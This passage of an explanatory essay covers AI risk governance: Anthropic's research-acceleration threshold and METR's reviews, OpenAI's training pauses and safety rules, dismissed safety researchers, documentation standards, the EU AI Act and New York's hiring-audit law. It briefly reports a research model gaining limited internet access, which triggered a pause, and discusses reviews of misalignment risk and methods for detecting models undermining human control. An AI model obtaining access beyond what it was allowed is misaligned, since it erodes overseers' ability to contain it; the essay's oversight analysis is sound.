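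Nobody can measure progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. If the estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2, the chance that the true factor is at least two is about 44%. Under the break-even rule, if missing a real crossing is four times as bad as declaring one too early, a company should declare a crossing once its chance exceeds 20%. The threshold has other conditions, so the chance that all of them held was lower than 44%. Still, a company that waits until it is nearly certain will usually declare too late.

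Anthropic told prospective investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day the company said that it had met the threshold, based on its forecasts for future models and the overall pace of its progress, not on the performance of its current models. Zinner points out that the two conclusions can both be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

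Declaring a threshold met on the basis of a forecast is nearly the opposite of normalisation of deviance. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has been done, and Anthropic admitted that it did not notice an earlier acceleration until after it had happened. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, reads METR's findings as evidence that the threshold had already been crossed, which would mean that even the forecast came late.

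Outsiders can't check the forecast, however, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy commits it to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and further risk reports, but does not require it to stop development. External review becomes compulsory when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. Since Anthropic based its declaration on future models, it is unclear whether any current model counts.

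### What METR could and could not check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. The concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the main point.

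An earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dealt with the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. A conclusion that depends on limited abilities becomes less reliable with each more capable model, so it needs an expiry date.

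Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to act as a check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but it published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, including its view that the public report understated the acceleration.

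Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured, standardised, falsifiable claims about risk, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. More independent reviewers would not solve this problem, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its policy, but not whether a threshold is in the right place if nobody agrees on how to measure the risk it is meant to limit.

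### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two reasons for greater caution, a security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. To its credit, OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, though it is hard to know whether the company would have paused without the Hugging Face incident.

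Under OpenAI's new rules, monitoring tools must alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The teams don't have to prove that the activity is dangerous before pausing, whereas the engineers on the night before the Challenger launch in effect had to prove that flying was unsafe.

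This default will cause some unnecessary pauses. If failing to stop a real problem is 200 times as bad as interrupting a training run for no reason, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem exceeds about 0.5%. Some of the August restrictions lasted longer than two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many jobs would stay paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems.

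The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

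OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the resulting rules in November. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Frontier training runs without live internet access. A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) also reported. That figure excludes the time taken to detect a problem and decide what to do, which would still account for most of the delay under the August deadlines.

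In August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By December the company wanted shared industry thresholds, with developers required to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves the exact thresholds open. Shared thresholds would weaken the case for clauses about competitors, but only if someone could verify that every developer complied.

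### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside reviewers depend on what employees are allowed to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says that an investigation found the researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

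The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have sound reasons to control information about its models, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a valid concern. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what OpenAI's written rules allowed staff to tell METR, whether the three knew those rules, and whether the company had punished similar breaches unrelated to safety.

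The dismissals could still discourage colleagues from speaking openly even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because those colleagues may not know which conversation broke the rules. A developer can reduce this risk by stating in advance which topics staff may discuss with an evaluator, and by letting someone outside the management chain review any discipline that follows. Anthropic's policy covers part of this by letting staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, with a choice of recipients. A board member must be among the recipients if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns publicly.

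### Fixed thresholds or revisable ones

The best argument for a fixed threshold is that a company sets it before it knows which product the threshold will delay. Once a valuable model is ready, every flaw in the rule becomes easier to see, and the people arguing for an exception know far more about the model than those who might object. Fixed thresholds also let others plan. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's rewrite of its policy broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions.

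Early thresholds were partly guesses. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company concluded that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify those safeguards. Keeping a threshold that measures the wrong thing wastes effort and may divert attention from an unforeseen danger. Revision can also make a rule stricter, as when OpenAI made it easier for staff to report users to the police.

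A threshold offers little protection if managers keep granting exceptions to it, even if it never changes on paper. NASA's launch constraint was still formally in force when Challenger flew. An organisation that has waived the same rule three times should either enforce it or openly change it, since critics can at least examine an open change.

### Telling learning from loosening

Three tests help distinguish a revision based on learning from one made for convenience: whether the organisation made the change before it knew which result the change would affect, whether it published its reasons, and whether someone independent, with the power to refuse, agreed. Anthropic's record is the easiest to examine because the company publishes a changelog. These four revisions all relaxed a requirement or made a threshold harder to meet.

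| Revision | Made before the result was known? | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: evaluations every six months instead of three | No, it had just missed the old deadline by three days | Rushed tests are worse tests |
| May 2025: more types of insider excluded from a security standard | Probably not, since it released the first model under that standard eight days later | Insider theft adds little to the risks the standard covers |
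| February 2026: general promise to pause removed | Partly, since no rival had yet forced the choice, but ruling out a threshold had become difficult | A lone pause could make the world less safe |
| July 2026: narrower research threshold | Unclear, since it came a week before the date its next risk report covered | The old wording included cases without runaway progress |

All four changes pass the test of published reasons, and the reasons are at least plausible. None clearly passes the test of timing. On independence, the changelog records no outside approval for any of them. The current policy requires the board to approve changes in consultation with the trust, which can advise against a change but has no stated power to block it.

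A revision that fails the timing test can still be right, because people often discover that a rule is badly written only when they try to apply it. The July change, for example, narrowed the threshold, but Anthropic declared the narrower version met four months later. The change may have delayed that declaration but did not prevent it. As of 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

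When a company loosens a threshold after seeing the result, it should need stronger evidence on the other two tests. It could also apply the old and new thresholds side by side for a year and publish both results, as a monitoring team measures stored cases with both methods before resetting a baseline. If the two always agree, the revision mostly changed the wording. If a model passes only under the new threshold, someone with no stake in its release should decide whether to accept the difference.

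Tightening a rule after an accident, as OpenAI did in August and September, needs less scrutiny of this kind because the company gains little from it in the short term. The risk comes later, when the accident has faded from memory and the 30-minute rule has stopped several expensive training runs unnecessarily. Someone will then propose extending the deadline to two hours. That may be sensible if OpenAI has recorded every alert and can show how long staff need to check one.

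## Documentation standards and their effect on decisions

A record of OpenAI's alerts would be a log, one of several kinds of document that organisations keep about an AI system. People use each kind to answer a different question. The examples come from the invented benefits agency.

| Document | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | What data did the makers use? | Past questions to advisers, nearly all in fluent English |
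| Model card or system card | What does the system do, and where does it fail? | Wrong answers in 0.2% of conversations overall, but 2.1% for one group |
| Impact assessment | Who could it hurt, and how? | Claimants who miss a payment because of bad advice |
| Risk register | Which risks are open, and who owns them? | "Worse answers in poor English: open, head of risk" |
| Log | What happened? | The time, model version, question and answer |
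| Decision record | Why did someone allow it? | The head of risk's reasons for leaving the chatbot on |
| Safety case | Why do the makers think it is safe? | An argument, with evidence, that wrong answers will stay below 0.5% |

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed the datasheet because machine learning had no standard process for documenting data. Model cards followed in 2019. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) lists the nine sections originally proposed for model cards: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance (such as demographic groups), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results broken down by those factors, ethical considerations, and caveats. A system card covers the whole product, including the instructions and filters around the model. A card about the model alone would not have covered the changes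 that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026.

A risk register cannot replace decision records, though people often treat it as if it could. Staff update a register as risks change, so last year's entry may have disappeared. Nobody should edit a decision record after the decision. If the organisation changes its mind, someone writes a new record and links it to the old one. A log cannot replace decision records either, because it can show that a chatbot was running on a certain day but not whether anyone with authority knew it had a fault.

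### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act specifies what documentation for high-risk systems must contain and how long it must be kept. These duties start with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*.

| Article | What the provider must do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Write technical documentation before release, with at least the contents listed in Annex IV | Keep it up to date |
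| 12 | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents, outside assessors' decisions and the declaration that the system complies | 10 years after release |
| 19 | Keep the automatic logs that are under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless another law differs |

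Future of Life Institute's *Annex IV* gives the full list of contents, which has nine headings:

1. a general description, including the system's purpose, versions, hardware and instructions for use
2. how the provider developed it, including design choices, training data, human oversight, tests and cybersecurity
3. how it performs and how people control it, including its accuracy for specific groups and the unintended outcomes the provider can foresee
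4. why the performance metrics are appropriate
5. the risk management system
6. relevant changes over the system's life
7. the technical standards the provider applied
8. the declaration of conformity
9. the plan for monitoring the system after release

The second heading is the most demanding. The provider must explain the reasons and assumptions behind its main design choices and describe any trade-offs it made to comply with the Act. Where relevant, it must supply datasheets describing the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports.

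Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones known as small mid-caps, may use a simplified documentation form, which the Commission must create. The documentation is for national authorities and official assessors, so the public will not normally see it.

Annex IV comes close to requiring decision records, but it does not require providers to record who objected to a design choice or why a faulty system was left running. Providers must describe the changes they make to a system, but leaving it running is not a change. The description of the risk management system might mention such a decision, but Annex IV does not require it to.

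The retention periods are poorly matched. Five years after a harmful answer, an authority could still read how the provider had tested the system, but the answer itself might have been deleted after six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the log-retention rule, which lets other laws set a different period, particularly laws on personal data. Keeping every conversation for ten years would seriously intrude on privacy. A reasonable compromise is to keep the logs that staff relied on for a recorded decision as long as the decision record, with names removed where possible, and to delete the rest on schedule.

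The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating whether people are eligible for public benefits. The benefits chatbot advises on eligibility but does not decide claims, so lawyers could argue about whether these articles would cover it.

### A decision record for the benefits chatbot

Suppose the advisers trace the chatbot's high error rate for people writing in a second language to messages in poor English, which make up the same 5,000 conversations a week. The head of risk must decide what to do about this ethics risk. A real record would also name the people involved.

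| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 2 November 2026 |
| Question | Should the chatbot keep answering people who write poor English? |
| Evidence | Advisers checked 2,000 conversations in poor English and found 42 wrong answers (2.1%, probable range 1.5% to 2.8%). They found two in 2,000 other conversations. Of the 42, 32 were about disability or redundancy. |
| Scale | About 105 wrong answers a week in 5,000 conversations |
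| Not known | How many people gave up before they got an answer |
| Options | A: change nothing. B: send disability and redundancy questions in poor English to human advisers (1,500 conversations a week, seven full-time staff). C: send all 5,000 to human advisers (24 full-time staff). |
| Decision | Option B from 4 November. Engineers to work on the remaining topics. |
| Reasons | B should prevent about 80 of the 105 wrong answers. Only eight advisers are free, and under C they could take about 1,700 of the 5,000 conversations. |
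| Harm accepted | About 25 wrong answers a week, which may cost claimants £1,250 in total |
| Dissent | The senior adviser wanted C, because the chatbot would still get about 0.7% of the other 3,500 conversations wrong, above the 0.5% tolerance. The equality officer warned that software that detects poor English could single out foreign nationals. |
| Reply | The agency will accept the breach of tolerance for six weeks only. It will not store the detector's results, and anyone can ask for a human adviser. |
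| Owner | Head of risk |
| Review | 14 December 2026, with a new sample of 2,000 conversations that the chatbot still handles. More than ten wrong answers sends the case to the chief executive. |

The entry on accepted harm is probably the one managers would most like to leave out. In it, the agency records that it expects some people to lose money because of how they write, and that it chose to let this continue for six weeks. The agency could have described the same decision as "residual risk is acceptable", but a reader could not then tell who bore the risk or how large it was.

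Recording the dissent also helps when the December sample is reviewed. If the sample contains 14 wrong answers, the senior adviser was right that option B would leave the error rate too high, and the chief executive can read the argument for option C, written before anyone knew the result. If it contains four, the engineers' work has probably succeeded.

### Whether an outsider could reconstruct the decision

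A record is adequate if someone who took no part in the decision could reconstruct the decision from it. An internal auditor could test this by picking ten decisions made a few months earlier and reading only their records and the evidence they link to. For each decision, the auditor would write down what the decision-maker knew, which alternatives they rejected and why, and what would have changed the outcome, then compare this account with what the people involved remember.

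The chatbot record should pass because a stranger could work out that 32 of 42 errors corresponds to about 80 of 105, see why the agency rejected option C, and check the staffing figures. An entry such as "Language performance reviewed, risk accepted, monitoring continues" would fail because it gives no evidence, alternatives or reasons, though it might still satisfy a rule that only requires every decision to have an entry.

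An outsider can find the record of a decision complete without agreeing with the decision. An auditor might, for example, think that six weeks above the tolerance is too long. Judging the record separately from the decision is useful because a complete record makes a bad decision easier to challenge.

The test can confirm only the stated reasons. A head of risk who chose option B mainly to protect the budget could write that too few advisers were free. Requiring staff to write the record before the decision takes effect, with a time stamp they can't alter, at least prevents them from inventing reasons once they know how things turned out. Asking dissenters to write their own entries makes it harder for others to soften their objections. A court could use a record with those two safeguards to settle whether OpenAI's managers overruled their staff in the Tumbler Ridge case.

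### Whether documents help people notice problems

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, ran a small randomised experiment on datasheets. She gave 23 machine learning engineers a plan to build facial recognition for a chain of jewellery shops, which wanted to identify repeat thieves and eventually to predict suspicious behaviour. The plan came with 171 sample photos, 89% of them of white people and 71% of men. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also got a datasheet. All 23 thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they worked. Boyd then interviewed them, ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

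| When the engineer first named an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In reply to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The engineer who never named an issue had a datasheet but did not open it. Boyd concludes that datasheets help engineers notice ethical issues. The result leans that way, as 64% of engineers with a datasheet noticed an issue unprompted, compared with 33% of those without one. But if datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about 22% of the time. An experiment would need about 40 engineers in each group to reliably detect a real difference of this size.

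The datasheet also made problems with the data easier to notice than they might be at work, because it stated that the photos were mostly of white men and that the people in them might not have consented. A datasheet by someone who had missed these problems would have helped less. Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about racial bias and policing.

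There is also weak evidence from the experiment that datasheets change engineers' decisions, which matters more than helping them notice problems. The four engineers who considered replacing the photos with a different dataset all had the datasheet. However, this was one of several comparisons Boyd could have made, and an engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project.

One engineer joked through most of the datasheet and repeatedly said its contents didn't matter for the task. But when the engineer reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the effect on the people in the photos, and saw that the answer was no, the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". A template that requires someone to write "no" can therefore be useful even when the person filling it in has done nothing about the problem.

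The direct question took the least effort of any intervention in the experiment. Eight engineers had named no ethical issue before Boyd asked it, and seven of them then named one. This result had no comparison group, and a leading question encourages people to give an answer, but most of these engineers evidently knew enough to see a problem once someone asked.

Bhat and colleagues tested whether prompts could similarly affect people who write model cards. They built a tool called DocML that displays the standard sections beside the programmer's code, explains what belongs in each, links to good examples and warns about empty sections before export. They asked 16 data scientists to choose a model, build another and update an incomplete model card. Three of the eight who used DocML added something about ethics, compared with none of the eight without it. A gap this large would arise by chance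 about 20% of the time, so the evidence is about as weak as Boyd's.

Accuracy did not improve with DocML. The researchers had planted three places where the model card contradicted the code, so each group of eight had 24 chances to correct one. The DocML users made nine corrections and the others made ten. Participants had only about 20 minutes per task, so they may have lacked time to check. An organisation that relies on prompts to get sections filled in still needs a separate check that the contents are true.

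### What developers choose to write

Bhat and colleagues also examined 132 sets of public documentation for AI models, 30 of which did not claim to be model cards. Only 35% discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem or gave measurements of one. Only 32% stated when people should not use the model. The researchers checked whether a topic was present, not how well it was covered, so these figures overstate how much of the documentation covered these topics well. One company's section on ethics, for example, mainly stated that the developers had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data.

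*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern on a much larger scale. It analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022, covering about 43% of the models there but 90.5% of downloads. Developers had filled in the training section in 74.3% of cards, the limitations section in 17.4% and the evaluation section in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, the figures were 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation.

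Developers can describe from memory how they trained a model. Finding out where it fails takes extra work, and reporting those failures may put people off using it. Developers are therefore most likely to skip the sections that a risk manager most needs. Even when they completed the evaluation section, they tended to give one average for the whole test, which would have hidden the benefits chatbot's problem with poor English.

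Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. In one batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29% over three weeks, while downloads in a comparison group did not change significantly. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden the effect in the larger batch, but the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads. Downloads also measure only popularity, and a card that led people to reject an unsuitable model would have lowered them.

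These figures are now four years old and mostly concern small models that anyone could upload. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers large companies and scores how much they disclose about their data, models and users. The 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

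The researchers introduced harder questions about data and monitoring and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the fall from 58 to 41 does not mean that companies disclosed a third less. Much of the earlier rise also came from a change of method, because in 2024 companies could send in information they had not previously published. The clearest signs of decline are disclosures that stopped. For example, in 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

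The companies disclosed especially little about how people used their models after release and what effects this had. Outsiders would need this information to detect gradual harm. The companies disclosed more about safety and capability tests, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorised answers. Because the index measures disclosure, a company can score highly on it even if its models are unsafe. Index scores also partly reflect effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for the researchers scored considerably higher.

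### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 requires documentation from employers in New York City who use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The council passed the law in late 2021, but according to *Null Compliance* (2024), the department delayed it twice before enforcement began in July 2023.

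These audits often include an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. None of the law's three conditions depends on the result. Under this law, an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

The audits may also be weak. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits done under the law and found problems with the reliability of the data, the metrics and the range of demographic groups covered. Both work for a company that sells software for complying with the law, so they have an interest in better audits but also direct experience of how people carry them out.

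In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews. According to a commercial guide, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors re-examined 32 companies, among which the city had found one problem, and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The auditors had not proved that these employers broke the law, but even if only half of the 17 were real, the city would have missed most of the breaches.

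The city had the most trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. A company that has posted no audit may be breaking the law or may not use an automated tool, and nobody can tell which from its website. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. A duty to document therefore needs a way to find employers who ignore it. The city could ask the companies that sell hiring tools for lists of their customers and compare the lists with the posted audits.

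The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city has a similar problem with its own AI systems. City & State (2026) reported in August that another state audit had criticised the city for relying on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The increase could reflect more honest reporting or only greater use of AI.

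None of this shows whether the law has made hiring fairer, which would require comparing applicants' outcomes before and after employers acted on an audit. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, from which the city may learn something about effects.

### Box-ticking and accountability

Critics of documentation argue that it becomes form-filling, which takes up time and makes a dangerous system look well managed. There is good evidence of form-filling. On Hugging Face, only 639 model cards had a section on environmental impact, and software had generated 542 of those sections. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the completed sections on limitations included a disclaimer, which protects the developer at least as much as it informs the user. Language models can now draft a complete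 card in seconds, so a complete card is even weaker evidence that a person has thought about its contents.

Paperwork can also make an exception feel routine. Every waiver of NASA's launch constraint followed the procedure and did nothing to protect Challenger's crew.

Defenders reply that with records, people can later correct mistakes and hold someone responsible. The Challenger case also supports them, because Vaughan could use NASA's surviving documents to trace how engineers came to accept the damage. Readers of Anthropic's changelog could check which thresholds the company had loosened and when. In New York, state auditors could question the city's reviews because the law had defined what each employer was supposed to publish. In each case the benefit came from someone reading the records later, and the writers did not need to have been especially thoughtful.

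The case for documentation standards is convincing only if someone reads the records and has the power to act on them. A city department that requires bias audits but rarely checks for them gets little from the requirement. The prospect of accountability can also make records worse, because people who expect a lawsuit tend to write less or use vaguer words. An organisation can reduce that fear by promising not to punish staff for honestly recording a decision that turned out badly, while treating a missing or altered record as misconduct.

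Critics are most persuasive when they argue that organisations write too many documents. An organisation should periodically check which decisions each document affected in the past year and who outside the team relied on it. If it affected no decisions, nobody outside the team relied on it and no law requires it, staff should stop writing it. Decision records are likely to pass this test because they are short and organisations need them only for choices that matter. If the benefits agency wrote 100 a year, each taking an hour of staff time at £40, they would cost £4,000 a year. Forgetting the December review for four weeks would cost claimants about £5,000.

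Boyd's direct question takes even less effort. Before a release, the person in charge could ask each team member whether they have noticed an ethical problem, and write down the answers. Boyd cautions that people who hear the question at every meeting may learn to say no out of habit, and suggests asking it at irregular intervals.

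## What the main governance frameworks require

The benefits agency chose its own limit of 0.5% wrong answers, and would have found almost no official figures to use instead. The main frameworks for AI risk require or suggest that organisations set limits, but nearly all let the organisation choose the number. They differ much more in what happens to an organisation that sets a lenient limit or none at all.

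The frameworks also differ on whose losses count. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for US banks, defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* defines a risk as a possible event that affects an organisation's objectives. The EU AI Act is about harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank whose lending model unfairly rejects some applicants might therefore have a low model risk under the Federal Reserve's definition, unless an applicant sues.

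### Voluntary frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and an online playbook suggests actions for each. Both are voluntary for US organisations. The playbook describes a typical method of multiplying impact by likelihood and placing the result on a scale such as red, amber and green. Each organisation decides which colour is unacceptable.

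The playbook suggests that organisations document how much drift from baseline performance is acceptable. This is the right thing to document, but any figure would satisfy the suggestion. For escalation, the playbook recommends tested incident response plans and policies that protect whistleblowers. NIST is revising the framework and will then update the playbook, which still cites bank guidance that US regulators withdrew in April 2026.

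The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish two relevant standards. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for managing AI, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets them. The organisation must define criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It writes these criteria itself, so a certificate shows that it has a limit and a process for applying it, but the limit may be lenient. The standard includes a process for reporting concerns, and its guidance on monitoring mentions drift without giving a numerical tolerance. A company that stops following the standard can lose its certificate, which matters if customers insist on one. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO's general risk management guidance to AI. It also leaves the criteria to the organisation, and auditors do not certify organisations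 against it.

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* comes closest to supplying numbers. Its example likelihood scale runs from level 1 (below 5%) to level 5 (above 80%). Its impact scale includes the cost to citizens, from level 1 (below £1,000) to level 5, "catastrophic" (above £100,000).

These bands are the same for services of any size. On the earlier assumptions, each of the chatbot's wrong answers costs claimants £50 on average, so the baseline of 200 a week costs them £520,000 a year. If the agency counts losses over a year (the toolkit gives no period), the impact is catastrophic and the likelihood is also at the top level, so the chatbot would score 25 out of 25 on the day it launched. It would still score 25 if its error rate doubled, so the score could not reveal drift. A small service that handled 1,000 conversations a week and got 3% of them wrong would cost claimants £78,000 a year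 and score only 20, although each conversation would be 15 times as likely to go wrong.

The toolkit also describes five levels of risk appetite, from "averse" to "eager", for departments to adapt. A department with an "eager" appetite for fairness risk would accept projects with a high risk of unfair discrimination if the benefits were exceptional and it took steps to reduce the risk. Equality law applies whatever level a department picks, so that choice would often be unlawful. On drift, the toolkit recommends alerts when a system's live results differ from its pre-release tests, but does not specify how large the difference should be. It states no penalty for departments that ignore it.

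### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the foreseeable risks and reduce them until the remaining (residual) risk is acceptable. The residual risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. The Act does not define "acceptable", so the provider makes the first judgement. A provider that finds the residual risk unacceptable may not put the system on the market, according to VDE, a German technical association.

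Paragraph 8 of the same article, as given on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers to test a system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A provider must therefore set the pass mark before testing, though it can still choose an easy one.

The Commission's original proposal required "any" residual risk to be acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called that approach unworkable and recommended adding reasonableness, cost–benefit considerations, more involvement by affected groups and guidance from regulators. The final text partly addresses the criticism by covering only "relevant" residual risks, and only those that better design or technical information could reasonably reduce. It still gives no method for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

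*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes linking acceptable risk to the existing principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. Suppose an automatic second check would halve the chatbot's 200 wrong answers a week. If it cost £100,000 a year and saved claimants £260,000, the agency would have to add it. If extra human checks would then prevent another 20 wrong answers a week, worth £52,000 a year, but cost £2 million, the agency could decline. The acceptable error rate would be 0.1%, compared with the 0.5% the agency chose for itself, and would fall as precautions became cheaper.

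Article 17 requires a written quality management system that covers who is responsible for what, how the provider handles incidents and how it monitors its systems. The quality management system is a natural place for an escalation procedure, but the article does not specify which problems must reach senior management.

The original text of Article 72, in Springlex's *Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), requires providers to collect and analyse performance data after release, throughout a system's lifetime, to check whether it still complies with the Act. It does not require them to set a drift tolerance, so a provider could pass its tests with an error rate of 0.2% and watch the rate climb to 0.45% over three years without ever having decided what rate requires action. The Act does require corrective action once a provider has reason to think that its system no longer complies,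 but that point is hard to identify without a drift tolerance.

The closest thing to a drift tolerance is in Article 43, which covers systems that keep learning after release. If a provider describes the expected changes in its initial assessment, changes within that description do not require a new assessment. In effect, the provider sets a limit on drift in advance. This limit would not cover a chatbot that does not keep learning, even if its answers become wrong because the law has changed.

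Most of these duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The amendment that postponed them, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

The missing standards matter because the Act relies on them for practical detail. One of them, EN 18228, ranks ways of reducing risk. According to VDE, it puts safer design first, protective measures second, and information or training for users last. The UK toolkit has no such ranking, and its options for poor accuracy include telling users that they rely on the system at their own risk. For the benefits chatbot, that would move the risk to claimants, who are least able to check an answer.

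The amendment also makes some ethics risks easier to measure. It lets more organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

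### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

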